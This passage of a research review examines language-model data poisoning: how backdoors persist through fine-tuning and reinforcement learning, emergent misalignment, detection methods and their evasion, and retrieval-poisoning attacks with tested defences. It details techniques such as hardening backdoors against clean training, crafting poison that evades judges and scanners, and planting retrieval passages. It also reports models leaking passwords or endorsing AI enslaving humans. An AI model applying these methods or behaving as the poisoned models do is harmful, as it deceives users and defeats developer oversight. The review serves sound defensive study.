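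| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models trained on clean data never produced the command, even with the trigger. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and they scored about the same as the clean models on ordinary tests.

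Counting 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who can reach many users, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is in any one conversation. The rare-string results also suggest that success depends heavily on the request. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in a small group of requests.

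Results also varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, three runs that differed only by chance had final results ranging from 24% to 84%. The averages for both triggers rise with model size, but a single run could easily have failed to show this.

At lower doses the attack was much weaker. With the rare string and 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. With 20 times as much poison (0.01%), it did so on 0.8%. Hu and colleagues ran each dose only once and attributed the lower rate at the higher dose to chance. They also cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues left that question open.

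### Preferences that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues, whose estimates for planted comments appeared earlier, also trained models on this kind of text to make them prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and poison made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the training data. They measured preference by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. A neutral model should favour the attacker's company about half the time.

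With 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for its clean counterpart. Supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept more of the planted preference, with its gap falling from 18.6 points to 7.4. The remaining effect in the largest model was about the same at all three doses of poison, although the highest was 100 times the lowest, so some of it may be noise.

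### Why one lasted and the other faded

The amount of poison does not explain the difference. Both experiments tested a poison share of 0.1%, or about 52 million tokens for Graf's largest model and 100 million for each of Hu's.

The choice of measure explains a little of the difference between Hu's and Graf's results. Allowing only one try lowers Hu's best result from 92.7% to 50.9%, which is still far above the clean models' zero. Graf's measure is more sensitive, because it can detect a slight shift in probabilities that would rarely change a written answer. If it shows almost no shift after fine-tuning, the preference has faded.

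Another possible explanation is the kind of behaviour planted. Clean chat examples don't contain the trigger, so they don train a model to drop the backdoor, but they do train it to answer questions fairly. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the full explanation. They planted product preferences and false factual beliefs in models of up to 7 billion parameters, also at 0.1%, and a consistent bias remained after supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of answers. Their backdoor for harmful requests had a trigger but did not survive, while their gibberish backdoor survived at a dose of just 0.001%.

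Hu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the way the attacker writes the poison affects whether it works. Some of their poisoned documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, while others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the documents stated the rule and 3.2% when they demonstrated it, with the same dose and post-training. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response without changing a belief. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly.

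Graf's poison was closer to the weaker kind, since it was made up of questions with model answers. It was also repetitive, with 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At roughly 50 tokens per text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters would have been trained on each one about 26,000 times. By contrast, Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles.

Post-training probably contributed as well. Half of Hu's main fine-tuning set taught the model to use a command line, the skill the backdoor needs. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, success rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after supervised fine-tuning. Graf's fine-tuning consisted of general chat, which was much closer to the planted behaviour. Of these explanations, only the wording of the poison is supported by a direct comparison. To separate the others, researchers would need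 to plant both a preference and a backdoor in the same models and give them the same post-training.

The two experiments also found opposite results for model size, even though the size ranges overlap. In Hu's experiment, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Differences in data can't explain this, because all the models were trained on the same amount of text and poison. In Graf's experiment, the largest model kept less of the preference than the smallest, even though the data grew with model size and the largest was trained on about 20 times as much poison.

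### Clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Other experiments test model poisoning by starting with a finished model that already contains a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a backdoor that made them send out the user's passwords. At first, it worked in every test. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, it worked in 8% of tests in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then changed those rates by at most one percentage point.

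An attacker can prepare for clean training. Suppose L is the model's error on the backdoor task, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. Let g_b and g_c be the gradients, which give the directions in which the errors on the backdoor and the clean task rise fastest. After one clean training step of size η,

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

Learning the clean task weakens the backdoor if the product of the backdoor and clean-task gradients, g_b · g_c, is negative, and strengthens it if the product is positive. Zhan and colleagues adjusted their poisoned models before release to make the backdoor stronger and the two gradients more compatible. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the backdoor's success rate after all the clean training from 20% to 76%.

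The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterward. A buyer might have noticed that something was wrong, so the result for this model is weak evidence about attacks that preserve a model's abilities.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to send questions to an outside server controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did so in at most 0.2% of cases. But the server returned correct answers, so during reinforcement learning a model tended to score better when it used the server than when it attempted the same question without it. The training reinforced this behaviour,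 and the models ended up contacting the server for 40% to 98% of training questions and 13% to 30% of questions from other datasets.

Lai and colleagues did not alter the data or rewards used in reinforcement learning. The attack works only if the model has internet access during training and the server stays online. It also needs enough poisoned data at the start. In one test with a poison rate of 2%, the same reinforcement learning did not bring out the backdoor.

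The server could also give a model a lasting preference. When the server's replies advertised one brand of 3D printer, the open model Qwen3-8B began recommending that brand even without contacting the server. Mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% of answers. The attempt failed with Claude Haiku 4.5 because it refused to copy the advertisement. It still sent questions to the server, so safety training can block one part of an attack without stopping another.

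### Larger models and small fine-tuning sets

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of model size alone. They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, with up to 100 (2%) of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned more readily to answer harmful requests and to show political bias. They also tended to learn a backdoor for insecure code more readily, but that difference could have been due to chance.

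Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, was an exception, as its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how Google trained the models, or that the smallest version was unusually vulnerable. Gemma 3, the next generation, followed the general trend. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 30 datasets, each designed to make a model favour a particular public figure. The attack shifted the largest model towards more of these figures than it did the smaller models.

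These results agree with Hu's. They may also be compatible with Graf's, despite the apparent conflict, because Bowen and colleagues measured how readily a model picks up poison, while Graf and colleagues measured how much of it remains after later clean training. A larger model could be faster both at learning a planted preference and at replacing it.

### False medical claims

Medical falsehoods need no trigger, so they are closer to Graf's preferences than to a backdoor. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. Graf's results suggest that later fine-tuning could weaken such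 claims, but developers can't count on that, because Zhang's planted factual errors survived it.

### Flawed examples that change behaviour broadly

In all these experiments, the poisoned data trained the model in roughly the behaviour that the researchers later measured. In *Emergent Misalignment*, by contrast, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this without any trigger in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

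A control experiment suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without the wider change in behavior. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only after a trigger.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. This misalignment may be easier to undo than a hidden backdoor. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) largely restored a model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few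 hundred good examples.

Most or all of the examples in these training sets were flawed, far more than the few dozen that can plant a backdoor, so a few careless discharge letters are unlikely to have this effect. But the flaws need not be deliberate. A company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of bad answers from its own archive could change the model's behaviour well beyond the subject of those answers.

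## How well poison is detected in training data and trained models

A few dozen poisoned examples can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, so a developer has to find nearly all of them to keep backdoors out. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. A detector's detection rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags.

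### What a good detector would do for the hospital

Suppose an attacker has altered 250 of the hospital's 50,000 discharge letters. The hospital has a detector that catches 90% of poisoned letters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones:

poisoned letters flagged = 0.90 × 250 = 225

clean letters flagged = 0.02 × 49,750 = 995

That makes 1,220 flagged letters, of which only 18% are poisoned. The hospital can drop them all and lose less than 2.5% of its data, but 25 poisoned letters stay in the training set.

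Whether 25 is too many depends on the attack. Souly and colleagues' formula predicts that a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would succeed 86% of the time with 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of this size, and 67% of the time with 25. To get the success rate below 10%, the hospital would have to catch about 96% of the poisoned examples, leaving no more than about ten. If the attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, as the gibberish backdoor did in pretraining, the remaining 25 would be harmless. The hospital doesn't know which kind of attack it faces, so it can't assume that removing 90% of the poisoned examples reduces the risk by the same proportion.

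The number of flagged letters is also a poor sign of whether anyone has attacked, because the same detector would flag 1,000 letters in a folder with no poison. Reading a sample of the flagged letters is more informative. If 18% of them are poisoned, a random sample of 20 will include at least one poisoned letter 98% of the time, though this helps only if the reader can recognise it. The hospital should therefore leave the flagged letters out of the training data, read some of them, and still test the trained model.

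### Checking where the data came from

An integrity check compares a file with an earlier record of it, such as the image hashes described above. It catches any later change, however natural the new text looks, but not poison that was there from the start. If a doctor with a valid account writes 250 false letters, every signature and timestamp will be correct.

Lists of known bad files don't work against Poison Fountain, the protest project described earlier, because its server generates new text for every request. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) suggests blocking sources that people have publicly identified. The researchers searched Common Crawl's archives from the first half of 2026 and found output from three sites that feed junk to crawlers, all of which Reddit users had named. Blocking these sources doesn't require inspecting the text, but it works only against people who announce what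 they are doing.

### Looking for unusual or repeated text

Crude poison is easy to catch with a perplexity filter or a quality classifier. A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how unpredictable each document is, then drops the highest-scoring ones. Random tokens or a rare trigger word mid-sentence raise the score. A quality classifier is a model that rates how well written a text is. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), one rejected all of the poison, which the researchers had not tried to disguise.

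Fluent poison can look more ordinary than clean data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three tasks tested. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged up to 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in a set of general-knowledge questions and none of the poison whose trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed string. Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5%.

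High loss, meaning high model error on an example after some training, is not a dependable sign of poison. The same researchers ranked examples by loss and got AUROC scores of 0.029, 0 and 0. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the filter ranked almost every poisoned example as less suspicious than the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would have caught nearly all of them, but a defender would have to know to reverse it. With a different attack, in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random would.

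More complex anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like, have not done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones, and most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples.

The filters that developers run on web data mainly check form. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, three people read a sample of 322 Poison Fountain documents and found errors such as broken logic or invented facts in 68% of them. A public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Pipelines for web text kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of its prose, but they mostly rejected it because it was formatted like technical documentation, and they rejected genuine documentation too. The researchers also ran poisoned data from three published attacks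 through the filters, and it survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for its clean counterparts.

Near-duplicate clustering groups documents that share most of their wording, so it can expose an attacker who posts the same text many times. One home-made crawler trap reused a small pool of pages, and Common Crawl's 179 copies of its pages contained only 55 distinct documents, but all 14 stored responses from Poison Fountain were different. When Graf and colleagues added a duplicate-document filter to their test of planted comments, it did not change how many survived, because the filter compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page. Clustering could also flag the hospital's genuine discharge letters, since letters written from one template look alike.

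### Screening by another model

A language model can read every example and judge whether it looks malicious, which works when the bad content is visible. *Phantom Transfer* tested this on a backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, and the model caught 100% of the poison with a false-alarm rate of 6%. A simple filter for unusual word frequencies also caught all the poison, with no false alarms.

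The judge caught about 1% or less of the researchers' own natural-looking poison. When they told it the target and the method, it still caught at most 5.8%, close to its false-alarm rate on clean data. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers to a set of questions, compared with 80% when the researchers deleted examples at random. The attack also often survived when another model paraphrased every example.

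The test was severe because the researchers had already discarded every example that a similar judge flagged while they were building the poison, as an attacker who knew the defence would. But every example in the main training sets was poisoned, and in a separate test the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. An attacker who controls 250 of the hospital's 50,000 letters would therefore probably gain little from this method.

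Models are also unreliable at spotting plain errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, six language models judged the Poison Fountain documents by the same written criteria as the human readers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts was between 0.16 and 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

The best recent filtering result comes from datasets that combine text with other media such as images. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 98.4% across 19 poisoned datasets, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. Three other filters caught between 7% and 47%. TraceGuard's filter compares several features of each example, and plain discharge letters may not offer the same clues.

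### Outliers inside the model and influence

Two methods from 2018 look for poison in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Activation clustering sorts the examples that share a label into groups, on the theory that poisoned ones will form a small group of their own. The spectral signature method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction:

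sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for example i and h̄ is the average list. Both methods suit classifiers, where every poisoned example pushes the model towards the same wrong label. If poison produces activations like those of clean text, there are no outliers to find. *Phantom Transfer* tested versions of both methods that used text embeddings. The spectral version weakened the attack no more than random deletion did, and clustering helped only a little.

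Influence methods start from a bad answer and look for the training examples that caused it. They use the same arithmetic as the clean-training formula in the previous section. One training step on example z changes the error on the bad behaviour b by about −η (g_b · g_z), so the examples with the largest products contributed most. These methods are useful after an incident, but they can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered, because there is no bad answer to trace.

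*GradSentry* (2026) avoids that problem by looking for unusual patterns in each example's own gradient. The researchers also ran their filter on datasets with no poison, a test that many evaluations omit. On several of them, two rival filters discarded noticeably more clean examples than GradSentry's did.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A capability test uses a fixed set of questions, so it misses a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a small model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before the backdoor was added. The phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. That allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ phrases of the same length,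 so adding more ordinary questions barely improves the chance of including the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Researchers have tried to work backwards from a suspect model to its trigger. In a 2023 competition, participants searched for inputs that produced known malicious outputs. According to Khilar, gradient-guided methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers in one model, which is comparable to trying random sentences. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) add in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that it is difficult to tell the attacker's trigger apart from other inputs that happen to produce the same output.

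Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger.
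2. It collects strings that recur in this text.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and computes a score. The score is low if the model processes the string separately from the question, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and moves away from its normal answer.
4. It tests the ten lowest-scoring strings and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its behaviour.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. The scanner often doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger exactly, since part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. A rival scanner did nearly as well on some models, and another detected far fewer backdoors even when the researchers gave it the planted behaviour.

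These results are good but narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and fixed reply. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the scanner, and they note that such an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an online service.

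An outside test suggests that backdoors triggered by a topic may leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model built with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs sampled without giving the model a question, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered the idea behind the leaking step, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but a scanner that looks for recurring strings would have little backdoor-related text to search.

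### Reading the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It compares the model's parameters with those of the original and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token k. All fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares this strength, σ(k), with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) from a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

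The token with the highest score should belong to the trigger. This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, using trigger phrases that Khilar invented after finalizing the method. But in a small test, an attacker who knew the formula and trained against it reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor. A change in the training recipe can also cause false alarms. Before Khilar corrected for the overall size of the changes, the method flagged two of six clean models.

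The largest model in these tests had about half a billion parameters. Resilience Media (2026) reported that TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research programme, found that this approach, weight analysis, is fast but becomes less effective as models get bigger and more complex.

False alarms make some scanners hard to use. A scanner tested in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models, but it also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's output back to it, since this might produce a trigger by chance. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, a clean model would have a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds.

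### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. It can detect when someone uses a backdoor's trigger, so defenders don't need to find the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on models that researchers had backdoored themselves, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger. Probes could miss a backdoor that changes the activations less or in another direction.

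Being able to detect a trigger inside a model does not necessarily provide a way to stop the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Disabling many of these features rarely stopped the planted behaviour, although disabling some others did.

### Audits of the finished model

An auditor can combine several methods. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could question both models, run a test of harmful requests and adapt that test to a suspected attack, for example by adding a possible trigger from the data. It then gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. The test covered eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20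 audits of each. The detection rate depended on the tools and on how many false alarms the researchers allowed:

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
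| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The adapted test helps because it supplies the trigger that the standard test lacks. However, the 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single audit. Only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, and avoiding that false alarm reduces detection with all tools to 6.2%. Some apparent false alarms were also partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the auditor with misleading training data, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker could succeed.

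Auditors have less information to work with when they don't suspect a particular trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions revealed something odd in every evaluation of models with an open bias, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the bias appeared only after a trigger. The hospital has an advantage over someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger, because it can search its own training data for clues.

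### Who has the advantage

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. The attacker can't change text that a crawler has already stored, and a developer who keeps the data can search it again later with a better detector. The attacker must also guess what later training the backdoor will have to survive.

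The usual reply is that inspecting data after the attacker has poisoned it doesn't help if the poison leaves little to find. *Phantom Transfer* supports this, since even a judge that knew the target and the method missed at least 94% of the poison. The attacker can also move second if a filter is public, by testing drafts against it before posting them, as Khilar's attacker did with the weight-reading method.

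Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who builds a model's parameters directly can hide certain backdoors from any efficient inspection of those parameters. A backdoor planted through data must be learnable from examples, and Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with access to the parameters could therefore reconstruct it. That would favour defenders against data poisoning, but not against someone who supplies a sabotaged model.

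Anthropic's argument is most convincing for a large developer that stores its data, keeps some detectors private and rechecks it as methods improve, and much less convincing for a hospital that runs a public filter once.

### Known and unknown attacks

Detection tests measure how well methods find attacks that researchers already know how to build. Egler and colleagues' 56.2% detection rate is an average over eight attacks, and the rate for an untested attack could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Khilar tested on new trigger phrases, which is a stronger check than reusing old ones but still covers only one kind of backdoor. Certified training aims to prove that a limited number of altered examples can't change a result, so it would not depend on recognising the attack.

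Some evaluations omit figures needed to judge how well a filter works even on known attacks. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters for retrieved passages and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold they used. Without that rate, the hospital couldn't work out how many clean letters the filter would wrongly remove.

If Microsoft's scanner finds nothing in the hospital's model, the model is less likely to have a backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed trigger. The result provides very little evidence about whether the model has a backdoor that responds to a topic.

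## Simulated attacks on retrieval sources and tests of defences

Poisoning a retrieval source does not change the language model, so scanning the model for backdoors would not detect the attack. Researchers simulate such attacks by adding poisoned passages to a test system's document collection and counting how often the system gives the answer the attacker wants.

### What a poisoned passage has to do

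A poisoned passage works only if the retriever fetches it for the target question and the model then repeats its false claim. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it almost perfectly but contains no answer, while a persuasive false article may use such different wording that the retriever ranks it too low to fetch.

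Zou and colleagues gave each passage one part for each condition. In the simplest version, the attacker copies the question and adds a short false statement written by a language model. The attacker must know the question but needs no access to the retriever or the answering model.

The researchers also tested the copied question and the false statement separately on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. When the passages contained only the question, the retriever fetched all of them, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they contained only the false statement, the retriever fetched about half of them and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. With both parts, it succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the false statement worked every time without the copied question.

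### Five passages among millions

The main experiment used 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches with passages from the web. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set. For each question, they had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer, then planted five passages supporting it. The system retrieved five passages per question. Across the three collections and eight language models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, it gave the invented answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions.

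These figures may be slightly too high, because the scoring program counted a success whenever the planted answer appeared anywhere in the output. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions answers by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

The planted passages had almost no effect on questions they did not target. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions, and the system fetched a planted passage for 0.3% of them and changed none of its answers. A hospital that checked its system with a routine set of questions would probably not notice the attack unless the set included a target question.

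### Why the size of the collection barely matters

A poisoned passage p competes only with genuine passages that are close to the same question q. In a system that fetches five, a single poisoned passage gets in if

cos(q, p) > s₅

where s₅ is the score of the fifth-best genuine passage. Suppose 12 of the hospital's 400,000 passages discuss how long to take blood thinners after a hip replacement. Adding a million passages about asthma and broken wrists would leave s₅ where it was. The measurements agree with this. When Zou and colleagues put the Natural Questions targets to a system with 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times as many as before, the success rate with PaLM 2 only fell from 97% to 95%.

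Several planted passages can also crowd out the genuine ones. In the original test on Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five fetched passages came from the attacker, so the model saw little or no evidence for the right answer. Fetching more passages lowers the share of poisoned ones, but it makes every input longer and requires more computation. With 50 passages per question, at most five of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

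Genuine passages about the target question protect far better than sheer volume. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added either five or 30 correct passages for each of 100 target questions. This made the Natural Questions collection only 0.02% or 0.11% larger, but attack success rates fell sharply:

| Attack | Original collection | Five correct passages added per question | 30 correct passages added per question |
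|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction to give the wrong answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG (reworded version) | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Passage that makes the system refuse | 87% | 5% | 4% |

This is close to a best case for the defender. The researchers knew the target questions and had a model write correct passages for them. They also put the question at the start of each passage, which gave the correct passages the same ranking advantage as the poisoned ones. A real attacker could respond by planting more passages. Even so, a hospital could write several approved passages for each of the questions its staff ask most, which would be cheap and improve ordinary answers too. With five extra passages per question, accuracy without any attack rose from 82% to 98%.

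### Thirteen attacks under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers 13 attacks. Seven plant a specific wrong answer, three make the system refuse to answer a particular question, and three make it refuse to answer any question that contains a trigger. The standard test system used GPT-4o-mini and fetched five passages.

PoisonedRAG did worse here than in its original tests, succeeding on 62% of targets in Natural Questions and 65% to 91% in four other question sets. Much of the gap seems to come from the model used to write the poisoned passages. GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce a convincing false statement, and when Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead, the success rate on Natural Questions rose to 84%. They estimated the cost of the attack on that set at $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1.

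Details of the target system can matter as much as the attack. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never worked on Natural Questions when the system ranked passages by cosine similarity, but it worked 97% of the time when the system ranked them by dot product. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two embeddings. Ranking by dot product therefore probably lets an attacker raise a passage's score by giving it a longer embedding, which cosine similarity would cancel out.

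More elaborate retrieval systems were often about as vulnerable as the simple one. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 48% to 70% of Natural Questions targets in five of the six designs that Zhang and colleagues tried, but on only 11% in the sixth, FLARE. In FLARE, the model first answers from memory, and the system fetches documents only if the model assigns its own answer a low probability. Poison does no harm if the system never fetches it, but this benefit is limited to questions the model can answer by itself, which excludes questions such as what medication a particular patient was sent home with.

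Attacks also became weaker in conversation. Zhang and colleagues put each target question at the end of a five-turn dialogue, and the system rewrote the question before searching. PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell to 44%, partly because the retriever fetched fewer of the planted passages. The conversation results for forced refusals are less trustworthy, because the three trigger attacks scored 69% to 73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though the retriever fetched none of their passages. The model must have been declining to answer for some other reason.

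In agents that look up past solutions to similar problems, the success rate of an adapted PoisonedRAG attack ranged from 25% with GPT-4o to 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Systems that retrieve images along with text resisted the attack no better than text-only ones, and it succeeded against them 66% to 85% of the time.

### Attacks that need only one passage

Planting five passages for every question increases the chance that someone notices, so newer attacks try to use only one. CorruptRAG, an early example, presents the correct answer as out of date. Each of its passages is persuasive enough to compete with several correct ones, which may be why the attack held up best in the enriched collections above.

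*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) disguised a falsehood as a believable account of how accepted knowledge had changed. With one passage per question, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time on three question sets and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage, succeeded 22% to 46% of the time.

However, the collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million, then added 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. On average, more than two of the five passages fetched for each question were poisoned, although the attacker had written only one for that question. The others were about different questions and probably had little effect on the model's answer, but they took places that genuine passages would have filled in a normal collection. Success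 was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on the largest of the three collections, which had about 9,000 genuine passages. The researchers also tested one question set with up to 100,000 passages, and ToxicRAG's success varied less with collection size than CorruptRAG's, but they ran that test only once.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that one passage can be enough in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. They tested a system with an extra ranking step that stops many older attacks, using the standard collections of millions of passages. A single passage written to suit that step changed 58.6% of answers on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

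### Seven defences compared

Zhang and colleagues also tested each attack against seven defences. Some remove suspicious passages, while others change how the system searches or how the model uses what it finds. The success rates on Natural Questions were:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG (reworded) | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 87% |
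| Reword the question before searching | 62% | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Embedding-length filter | 61% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| InstructRAG: model must justify its answer | 57% | 41% | 62% | 0% |
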